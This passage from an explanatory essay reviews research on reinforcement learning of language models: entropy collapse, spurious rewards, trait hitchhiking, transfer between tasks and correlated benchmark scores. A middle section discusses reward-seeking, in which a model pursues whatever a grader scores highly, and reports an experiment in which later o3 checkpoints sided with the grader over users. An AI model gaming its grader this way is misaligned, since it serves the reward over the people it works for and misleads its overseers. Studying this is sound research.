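R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. As the entropy approaches zero, the score approaches b − a and stops improving. On this account, a model improves by losing variety in its outputs, and further training achieves little once that variety is gone.

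Developers have tried several ways to slow this down. One is to relax a safety limit in the training algorithm, which normally lets an update raise a token's probability by at most about 20% of its current value. A token with a 1% chance can reach only 1.2%, while one with a 90% chance can reach 100%, so the limit restricts rare tokens the most. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised the upper limit to 28%. Together with several other changes, this took a 32-billion-parameter model from 30% to 50% on AIME, but raising the limit accounted for only about two of those 20 points. The resulting model is one of the two that started nearly 30% ahead in Yue and colleagues' experiments and still fell behind.

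Cui and colleagues instead limited updates on the small share of tokens that contributed most to the loss of entropy. Average scores were about 2 points higher than with ordinary GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6 points higher for a 32-billion-parameter one.

A third idea is to change what earns the reward. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, gave more credit to correct proofs that the model had considered improbable, which increased the number of theorems it could prove in many attempts. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained directly for pass@k in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. If p is the success rate on a problem, a small improvement in p raises pass@k by this factor:

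k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

With k = 8, the factor is about 3.8 when the model solves a problem 10% of the time and nearly zero when it solves it 90% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on harder problems instead of those the model already solves reliably. In their experiments, a higher k let the model solve more of the harder problems, and gradually lowering k during training also improved pass@1.

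Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model. Added randomness varies a model's wording and small steps, but it doesn't necessarily bring back a whole method that the model has stopped using.

Lost variety could also matter for people who ask for only one answer, because they usually ask for another when the model's first attempt fails. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one or two approaches may keep returning to them, a bit like Sutskever's example of the two alternating bugs. None of these experiments tested such conversations.

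### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Rewards* with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that specializes in mathematics. They trained copies of it with different rewards and tested each on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
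| An incorrect answer chosen in advance | 24.1 |
| Pure chance | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, but they can strengthen its existing habits, because the limit on updates restricts rare choices more than common ones. When researchers removed the limit, random rewards no longer helped consistently.

Even before RLVR, this Qwen model already had a habit of reasoning by writing out Python code, though it couldn't run the code. It did this in about 65% of its answers, and those answers were more often correct. After RLVR, the share rose to over 90%. Llama and Olmo models didn't have the same habit, and they gained little or nothing from random or wrong rewards.

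Part of the gain may also have come from better formatting. Yue and colleagues note that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses unless the prompt includes examples. A grader that looks for the answer in a particular place will mark many of these wrong, so a model can gain points just by learning where to put its answer. The 13.8-point gain from rewarding good format is consistent with this.

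Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the Qwen model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, but it never did so on a newer set of problems. It had apparently seen much of the test in pretraining, so training that made its most likely outputs even more likely may also have helped it recall the answers. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems.

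The two explanations are compatible, and both are reasons to be careful with studies that rely on Qwen models and old mathematics tests. Those studies provide much of the evidence that base models catch up. A base model that has half-memorized the solutions will find many of them in 256 attempts. Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation, though, since Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern with Llama and on fairly recent programming problems.

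Scores can rise even when the rewards are meaningless, so a higher score after RLVR is weak evidence that the tasks taught the model anything. A developer who wants to know what an environment contributes should train a second copy of the model with random rewards and compare the two.

### Which habits spread

If RL strengthens some habits at the expense of others, it would be useful to know in advance which ones. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes this. In its simplest form it is:

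change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is 1 if an attempt has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that attempt's probability, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait tend to have a higher w.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed. A certain phrase appears in 30 of the successes and 20 of the failures, so its share is 50%. If training gives successful attempts a weight of 1.5 and the others a weight of 1, the average w is 1.2 and the covariance is 0.05. The phrase's share rises by 0.05/1.2, or about 4 percentage points, because it happened to appear more often in successful attempts, even though it did not help solve the problem. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and found that the equation closely tracked the traits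 of models trained with GRPO. Hitchhiking could explain some odd habits of RL-trained models, perhaps including the recurring character names that Schulman noticed in their stories.

A month later, Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a framework with a similar purpose, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several RL pipelines. They focus mainly on harmful traits, but they also predict that if a developer spreads the same amount of compute over more varied training, strategies that work across environments should gain an advantage over strategies that work in only one.

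A simplified example shows why the fixed amount matters. Suppose any strategy takes over once it has succeeded 100 times. In each environment, the model tries a local trick in 1 of every 100 attempts and a general strategy, which works everywhere, in only 1 of every 10,000. With one environment, the trick takes over after 10,000 attempts, while the general strategy would need a million. With 1,000 environments, each trick still needs 10,000 attempts in its own environment, or 10 million in total. The general strategy still needs only a million, because its successes in all the environments add up. A developer who can run 2 million attempts would therefore get the trick with one environment and the general strategy with 1,000.

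In this example, the general strategy wins when

number of environments > how often the model tries a trick / how often it tries the general strategy

which here means more than 100 environments. If the general strategy were ten times rarer at the start, it would take ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL*, an online post with a mathematical toy model, finds a similar trade-off. It also removes some of the force of an earlier worry, that a model could learn a separate trick for every format. The model could do that with unlimited training, but with a fixed budget spread over enough formats it won't have time.

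But the general strategy doesn't have to be a good one. *Physics of RL* is about reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it expects to score highly, whether or not the developers wanted it. This works in almost any environment with a grader, so training on varied environments should reinforce it, just as it reinforces checking one's work. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Which strategy training reinforces most will depend on how often the model tries each one at the start and how much reward each earns. Checking one's work is probably far more common at first, but reward-seeking may earn more in environments with graders that are easy to fool.

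The argument also assumes that practice in one environment changes what a model does in the others. If it doesn't, the model has to learn the general strategy from scratch in each environment, just as it does the tricks, and the strategy loses its advantage. Experiments on transfer can test this assumption.

Some evidence suggests that RL can encourage reward-seeking. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took copies of o3 from different stages of an RL run. They used invented documents to teach each copy that its grader liked one thing and that another authority, such as its users, liked something else. Copies from later in the run sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, by the pseudonymous vigji (2026), repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and found no such effect. That was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 probably had much less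 RL than o3, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Neither experiment tested the prediction directly, which would require varying the number of environments while keeping the amount of training the same.

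## What controlled training experiments show about transfer between tasks

Researchers can check whether practice in one environment changes what a model does in others by training it on one kind of task and testing it on another before and after the training. They know exactly what the training added, which outsiders rarely know about a commercial model.

### From 1,700 coding tasks to six benchmarks

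In October 2026, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI reported an experiment with Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. They trained it on 1,700 newly written tasks, 1,000 in the SWE-bench format and 700 in the Terminal-Bench format. Surge found no overlap between these tasks and those in any of the benchmarks it later used.

The model went through the tasks about once, with eight attempts at each. The reward was the partial credit described earlier, except that any attempt that broke an existing test got zero. Partial credit lets the model learn even from eight failed attempts, as long as some pass more checks than others. The zero reward keeps the model from breaking old features to add new ones.

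| Benchmark | Tasks | Main difference from training | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | New harness | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
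| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Revised version of 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Builds that take hours, new harness | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, so those gains could be luck. But if the training had no effect, pooling all six would give results this strong less than once in 1,000 tries, even counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as a single test.

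Surge collected the training tasks before DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 or SWE-Marathon came out, so it couldn't have copied them. The model trained in a bare loop where it could only type commands, much like the harness for four of the benchmarks. It also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which ran in a harness called Terminus 2, and on SWE-Marathon, which ran in Claude Code. Both harnesses were unfamiliar to the model, with different tools and prompts. The evidence from these two harnesses is weak, though. The SWE-Marathon gain is a rise from 1 to 5 tasks out of 20, and the "before" score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from another company's runs.

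The model gained least on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark closest to the training, where we might expect the largest gain if it had mainly learned a format. But Kimi K2.7 Code was already a coding model, and its earlier training may have already given it most of the benefit of practicing that format.

### Four work habits

Mehta and colleagues trace the model's better record of finishing tasks to four changes in how it works:

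- **It implements the whole request.** In a task with 20 requirements, the original model put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137.
- **It tests the request instead of its own code.** The original model wrote a feature that worked for only one of two required forms, then tested only that form.
- **It protects what already works.** Asked to stop a website's layout from shifting, the original model deleted two components that it should have kept.
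- **It builds an independent check.** For a program that decompresses files, the trained model first wrote a compressor so that it would have something to test with.

The trained model also worked faster, with the median DeepSWE attempt falling from 150 steps to 98.

These habits would be useful to any engineer. However, the researchers focused on tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed. The original model was bound to look careless on those tasks, even if the two models were equally careful on average. It would help to see the same comparison on tasks that only the original model passed.

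### How far the result reaches

Surge sells training tasks, so it benefits from a good result. It chose the final version of the model in advance and tuned nothing on the benchmarks, which made it harder to pick favorable numbers. But it ran the training only once, and a second run might have turned out differently.

All six tests involved automatically graded coding, so the study doesn't show whether the model got worse at something else, such as writing, or better at work that nobody has specified in detail. It also lacks a comparison model trained on 1,700 tasks automatically mined from old pull requests to match a benchmark. Without one, we don't know whether the experts' work mattered or whether any 1,700 decent tasks would have done as well.

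Even so, the result counts against the strongest version of the narrowness view. A model trained in two test formats improved on longer and harder work in new harnesses, so it apparently learned some engineering skills that weren't specific to those formats.

### From office work to software

The same group had already tried training outside software. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 long office tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages but no software engineering. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026), they trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional online shop for computer parts.

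| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | New office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Office work | Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| Office work | τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| Office work | BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| Office work | SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Office work | Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% |
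| Customer support | New support tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Customer support | Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Customer support | τ²-Bench, retail part | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Customer support | BFCL, several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer support | BFCL, single calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The most surprising result is that office training improved performance on SWE-Bench Pro. The model solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks, a gain of 2.6 standard errors, so the improvement is probably real. On Terminal-Bench 2, it solved only two or three more tasks.

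In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that the skills transfer because both kinds of work require a model to keep track of its goals over many steps. After the office training, the model ran a formal test in 73% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 38%. In one task, the original model made an outdated test pass by restoring the behavior it had been asked to change, while the trained model recognized that the test was out of date. The original model's mistake resembles Sutskever's example of the two alternating bugs, though one case doesn't show how often training prevents such mistakes.

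The office experiment doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Before the RL stage, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and may have picked up working habits from them. The reward also gave weak attempts a minimum score of up to 0.40 for using tools and finishing normally, so part of the improvement may come from giving up less often. Some training tasks used a command line, and some used tools taken from Toolathlon.

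The office model also got slightly worse on two parts of BFCL-V4. A second pass through the same 363 tasks did not improve the model, and by the third pass it had become worse.

The customer-support model improved on all four outside tests, and the number of Toolathlon tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19 out of 108. But these tests all involve using tools, so they are closer to the training than SWE-Bench Pro is to office work. The researchers attribute the gains to the quality, variety and realism of their environment, but they left it to future work to test this explanation by comparing the environment with cruder versions.

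### Small models in simple environments

Other researchers have found much weaker transfer, mostly with smaller models and simpler environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one text-based environment at a time and tested them in four others. The five environments were a shopping site, a search quiz, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world.

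Across the ten runs, success rose by an average of 46 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. In the worst case, training the larger model in the grid world cut its success at shopping from 28.6% to 10.3%. But skills transferred very well between tasks in the same environment. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its success on hard ones from 17% to 78%, apparently because it had learned a lot about that particular shop.

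Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training a model on one task can make it worse at others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its success rate rose by 36 percentage points on Sokoban but fell from 25.8% to 20.5% on household tasks and from 34.4% to 15.0% on shopping tasks. They then gave the model a round of imitation training and repeated the experiment with four environments. RL in any one of them lowered the model's success rate in all the others.

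Some environments did less harm than others, and realism didn't explain the difference. Sokoban is completely abstract, but training on it preserved other abilities better than training on the household simulation did. The less harmful environments tended to give the model more text to read and to require longer plans. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, so Liu and colleagues tested the effect of extra text directly by adding irrelevant details, such as a monitor in the house that displays a shopping page, to half of the attempts. After a model trained on shopping with these details, its household success rate was 25.8%, compared with 17.0% after training without them and 21.9% before training.

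This result is good evidence that variety in training favors general habits. A model can't rely on one fixed arrangement of text if the arrangement keeps changing. The result also makes Surge's emphasis on realism look doubtful, although the two groups used very different models and tasks.

### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same math problems. They trained one copy with RL, rewarding correct answers, and another to imitate a larger model's correct solutions.

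| Test | Before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but imitation badly damaged some other abilities and RL didn't. The very large gain in planning probably isn't transfer of mathematical skill. The starting model was fresh from pretraining and may not have given its answers in a form the grader could read until either kind of training fixed this. The gain in programming is better evidence of transfer because only the RL copy improved, but it isn't conclusive, since some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random.

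*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. According to Mehta and colleagues' summary, models trained with RL could apply what they learned to versions of a task with new rules or a new appearance, whereas models trained by imitation memorized the training versions. The new versions were closely related to the practiced tasks, so the finding provides little evidence about transfer to distant ones.

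Both studies compare RL with imitation, so they can show that RL narrows a model's skills less than imitation does, but not that RL makes a model general. They suggest that the training method matters when a developer trains on test-like tasks. Having a model imitate synthetic solutions, as Karpathy described, may do more harm than training it on the same problems with RL.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, are more pessimistic about RL. They compared 18 open-weight RL models with the models they were trained from. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the domains covered by the training and fell by 3.2 points in other domains. The second average depends heavily on a few extreme results, which range from a 28-point loss to a 24-point gain, but 12 of the 18 models scored lower outside their training domains. Eight also scored lower within them, which suggests that something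 besides narrowness affected the scores. The developers used many methods, and Hu and colleagues may not have tested every model under conditions that suited it.

They also ran their own experiments, training three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in programming and one in fields such as law and medicine. Training in mathematics helped with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming helped with law, finance or medicine. None of the three models significantly improved its overall performance outside its own domain. The gap between trained and untrained domains widened during training, then leveled off.

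### Why the experiments disagree

A rough way to compare these results is by how much of the gain on practiced tasks carried over to other tasks. The table also includes *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used RL to improve a 124-billion-parameter model at building web applications.

| Trained on | Gain there, in points | Tested on | Gain there, in points | Share carried over |
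|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 11.4 | Toolathlon | 6.8 | 60% |
| Office work | 17.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 5.8 | 33% |
| Web applications | 14.4 | Code editing | 2.2 | 15% |
| One simple environment | 46.1 | Four others, on average | 3.4 | 7% |
| Mathematics (Hu and colleagues) | 3.1 | All other domains | −1.8 | Negative |
| Sokoban | 36.0 | Shopping | −19.4 | Negative |

Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so only large differences mean much. Still, the shares range from below zero to more than half, and the studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

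Model size could explain the difference in transfer. The three models with positive transfer at the top of the table have between 122 and 357 billion parameters, and the others have 8 billion or fewer. Douglas suggested that large models may share more of what they learn between tasks. But Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same families, up to 32 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones improved mostly in the domains they were trained on.

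The kind of training may matter more. A small game has one set of rules, and a model that gains 50 points there has mostly learned those rules. The office collection has 27 categories of task, and its model made only about one pass through the tasks during RL. These differences, and the decline during later passes, fit the earlier argument that spreading a fixed amount of training over many formats leaves little time to learn each one's tricks.

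The model's starting point could also explain why Huan and Hu found different effects from training on mathematics. Huan's model came straight from pretraining and had a lot to learn about answering questions of any kind. Hu's smallest model had already learned to reason step by step, so it had less general skill left to gain from more mathematics. Commercial developers run many rounds of RL on models that are already very capable, so their situation may be more like Hu's.

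Jin and colleagues' study is probably the best guide to how a single round of focused training affects a large model. Scores on five tests outside web development all rose slightly, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. The one clear loss was within web development, where success at building tools fell from 32% to 24% while the other five categories of application improved. So the training was narrow in that it added little elsewhere, but it didn't damage the other abilities the researchers tested.

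### Leaving out cyberattack material

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. This was a natural experiment, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

The new model was 48 points ahead of its predecessor without the hacking material and would have been 57.5 points ahead with it. On the simplest reading, more than four fifths of the improvement came from something other than practice at hacking, such as better programming. That would be hard to explain if skills barely spread beyond the tasks a model has practiced.

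The simplest reading may be wrong, however. Successive models usually differ in much more than one kind of material, so the 48 points could reflect better pretraining or more computing power as well as transfer from RL. Removing the material probably didn't remove all of the skill, since ordinary lessons on fixing a server also teach a good deal about breaking into one. If Moonshot removed mostly text and not practice tasks, the case is weak evidence about RL environments. The loss was also larger than the drop in score suggests, since failures doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and the same change might have lowered the score on a harder test by many more points. Finally, this is a single test, and we don't know whether the two versions were identical in every other respect.

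### The missing experiment

Testing whether benchmark-like training makes models narrow requires comparing it with varied training on equal terms. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *EnvHarness*. They compared training agents on equal numbers of original software environments, newly generated ones, and originals with altered starting points or rules. As the number of environments grew, the altered ones kept improving the agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, while the other two kinds stopped helping. But the agents were tested on other tasks from the same benchmark, so the result is about learning a benchmark efficiently and doesn't show how the agents would perform on unfamiliar work.

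A better experiment would start with identical copies of one capable model. Some copies would train on thousands of repository and command-line tasks built to resemble public benchmarks. Others would train with the same amount of computing power on hundreds of kinds of work, from bookkeeping to planning a conference. Both sets of tasks would need equally reliable graders and similar success rates. The same people should produce both sets, because if experts wrote one and a program mined the other, any difference in results might be due to task quality. Each kind of training would need at least three runs to show how much results vary by chance. Another copy would train with random rewards as a control.

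All the copies would then take the public benchmarks and attempt work that neither group had practiced, such as using a hospital's own scheduling program or fixing a billing system after a vague complaint. The people who need the work would judge it without knowing which copy had done it. The three main possibilities predict different results:

| If this is true | Public benchmarks | Unfamiliar work |
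|---|---|---|
| Test-like training makes models narrow | Test-like copies lead | Varied copies lead |
| Both kinds of training build general skill | Test-like copies lead slightly, if at all | Both improve about equally |
| Skills hardly spread, whatever the training | Test-like copies lead | Neither improves much |

To test the effect of variety itself, the researchers should also train some copies of the model on ten kinds of task and others on a hundred or a thousand, keeping the total amount of training the same.

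The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose one copy succeeds at 50% of the unfamiliar tasks and another at 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, each copy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384 tasks

Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,560 tasks. With only 20 tasks, as in SWE-Marathon, the difference would have to be around 40 points to be detectable.

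A large developer could afford all of this. Foody reported that one training run used $500,000 of computing power, so six runs would cost about $3 million. If an expert spent an hour on each result and charged $100, judging the six copies and the original model on 400 tasks would add $280,000.

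## What correlated benchmark scores say about general ability

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can look for signs of general ability in existing scores. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks seem unrelated. A model that is very good at competition mathematics usually also beats older and smaller models at fixing software and answering chemistry questions. This could mean that training raises some general ability, since separate narrow skills seem less likely to all improve together.

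Psychologists have argued about a similar inference for more than a century. As Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called g, for general intelligence, influenced all the scores. Later researchers kept finding the pattern but disagreed about its cause.

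### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect agreement). Researchers who compare benchmarks often use Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a coding test and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a mathematics test. Four of them have ranks that differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

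Epoch AI calculated these correlations for about 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other fields. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test. The individual correlations are rough, because some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, moving one by two places lowers a perfect correlation to 0.7.

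Twelve benchmarks have 66 correlations between them, which is too many to take in at once. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and researchers report what share of all the variation it accounts for. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the share is:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

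With 12 tests, the first component explains 8% of the variance if the tests are unrelated, 54% if every correlation is 0.5, and 81% if every correlation is 0.79. A large first component therefore just reflects high correlations, and we shouldn't count it as additional evidence.

Factor analysis is similar but separates out whatever is specific to each test. With one general factor g, a model's standardized score on test j is λ_j·g plus a part specific to that test. The loading λ_j measures how strongly the test depends on g. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

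Neither method can show that the factor causes the scores. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a real ability that explains why the scores correlate. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson offered an alternative to the second idea. He proposed that each test draws on many small, independent abilities, and that different tests happen to share some of them. Suppose there are 100 such abilities, all equally important, and each test uses 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6, even though there is no general ability.

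Thomson's idea fits language models quite well. A coding test and an accounting test may both require a model to read long instructions, keep track of what it has done and give the answer in the right form. Practice at coding would then improve performance at accounting, but only through these shared skills.

### One number for every model

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the general factor as its starting point. It gives each model a single number for its capability, even if two models never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind it:

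score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, they should score about 39% and 79%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They acknowledge that no single number can capture everything a model can do, and say they used one for simplicity. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation.

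Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were optimizing for different things.

This method can detect when a developer has concentrated on one benchmark, because the model's score on it will be too high relative to its other scores. But if the developer trains for all the benchmarks, every score rises and the formula counts the increase as greater capability. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can overestimate some models that were optimized for certain benchmarks.

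The general factor also depends on which tests go into it. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate index for that field. The *ADELE technical blog* makes a related criticism of research on models' abilities, in which one study found a single factor and another found three.

### Deep ability or many separate purchases

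In November 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all the benchmarks had positive weights of similar size on it. The second component had high weights for office and computer tasks, and negative weights for video questions and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham couldn't tell what it meant until a colleague said, "it's Claude." The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

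A large first component is consistent with both worlds Burnham contrasted, a "deep" one with a single underlying ability and a "contingent" one in which developers work on each ability separately. Burnham thought AI had resembled each at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game go but could do nothing else, while early language models learned from ordinary web text and beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

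Burnham thought the "Claudiness" of the second component was a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. But the component was only just distinguishable from noise. Burnham had also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they were. Claude's weakness at mathematics didn't last. A year later, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude. We don't know whether Anthropic trained specifically for mathematics or whether general progress was enough.

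The underlying ability might also be fairly mundane. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that gains on the index may largely reflect how long a model can keep reasoning coherently. That ability would help with almost any long task but wouldn't be much like human intelligence.

An invented example shows why correlations can't easily separate Burnham's two worlds. Suppose a developer has one team for coding and another for law, and they share no data or methods. Each team improves its score by an average of 6 points per release. Luck puts each score 6 points above or below its trend:

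| Release | Coding score | Law score | Coding, compared with trend | Law, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 24 | +6 | −6 |
| 2 | 20 | 42 | −6 | +6 |
| 3 | 26 | 48 | −6 | +6 |
| 4 | 44 | 42 | +6 | −6 |
| 5 | 38 | 48 | −6 | −6 |
| 6 | 56 | 66 | +6 | +6 |
| 7 | 62 | 72 | +6 | +6 |
| 8 | 56 | 66 | −6 | −6 |

The correlation between the two raw scores is 0.84, and the first principal component accounts for 92% of the variation. Yet nothing the coding team did helped with law. When we subtract the trends, the correlation is exactly zero, because the two scores fall on the same side of their trends in four releases and on opposite sides in the other four.

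Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 would score far higher than GPT-2 XL on almost any test.

Subtracting the trend doesn't show whether a single deep ability drives both scores, though. Suppose one does, and it rises by the same amount with every release. Subtracting the trend then removes the ability and leaves only luck, so the correlation is again zero. A correlation can also survive the subtraction in the contingent world. If one developer can afford large teams for both coding and law while its rivals can afford neither, its models will lead in both fields, even among models released in the same month.

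### How much is due to release dates?

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) made this adjustment with real scores. The scores came from the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis on July 6, 2026, and covered 421 configurations on 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort. Only 96 had all 12 scores, so Zhu used those for the main tests.

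The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the data with random numbers. The first component accounted for as much variation as 9.53 separate benchmarks, while the first component of random data would rarely exceed 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only one factor.

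Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, since a single factor would by definition account for all of the shared variation. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. A curve based only on release dates explained about half of the differences between models on this factor (R² = 0.505).

Zhu then subtracted the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a large effect. The narrow miss matters much less than the uncertainty, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Release dates could therefore have no effect on this share or a very large one. With only one row per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

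After adjusting for release date, a comparison with random data still supported keeping only one factor. Release dates therefore don't fully explain why benchmark scores are correlated. Among models released at about the same time, some are better than others at nearly everything.

Zhu also checked whether one number is enough to predict a score. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench 2.1, imitate paid work or long tasks with tools. Zhu hid the scores on each of these in turn and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and three factors also better predicted scores on the eight more academic benchmarks. However, three factors did better only with linear prediction methods, while the average did better with methods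 based on decision trees, which made larger errors.

An average of other scores would not predict scores on benchmarks of paid work this well if those benchmarks measured something entirely separate. But when Zhu hid one of the four paid-work benchmarks, the average still included the other three, so some of the accuracy may come from their similarity to the hidden one. The result also doesn't show that any of the twelve benchmarks predicts performance in an actual job, because it only relates benchmark scores to each other.

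### Larger models are better at most things

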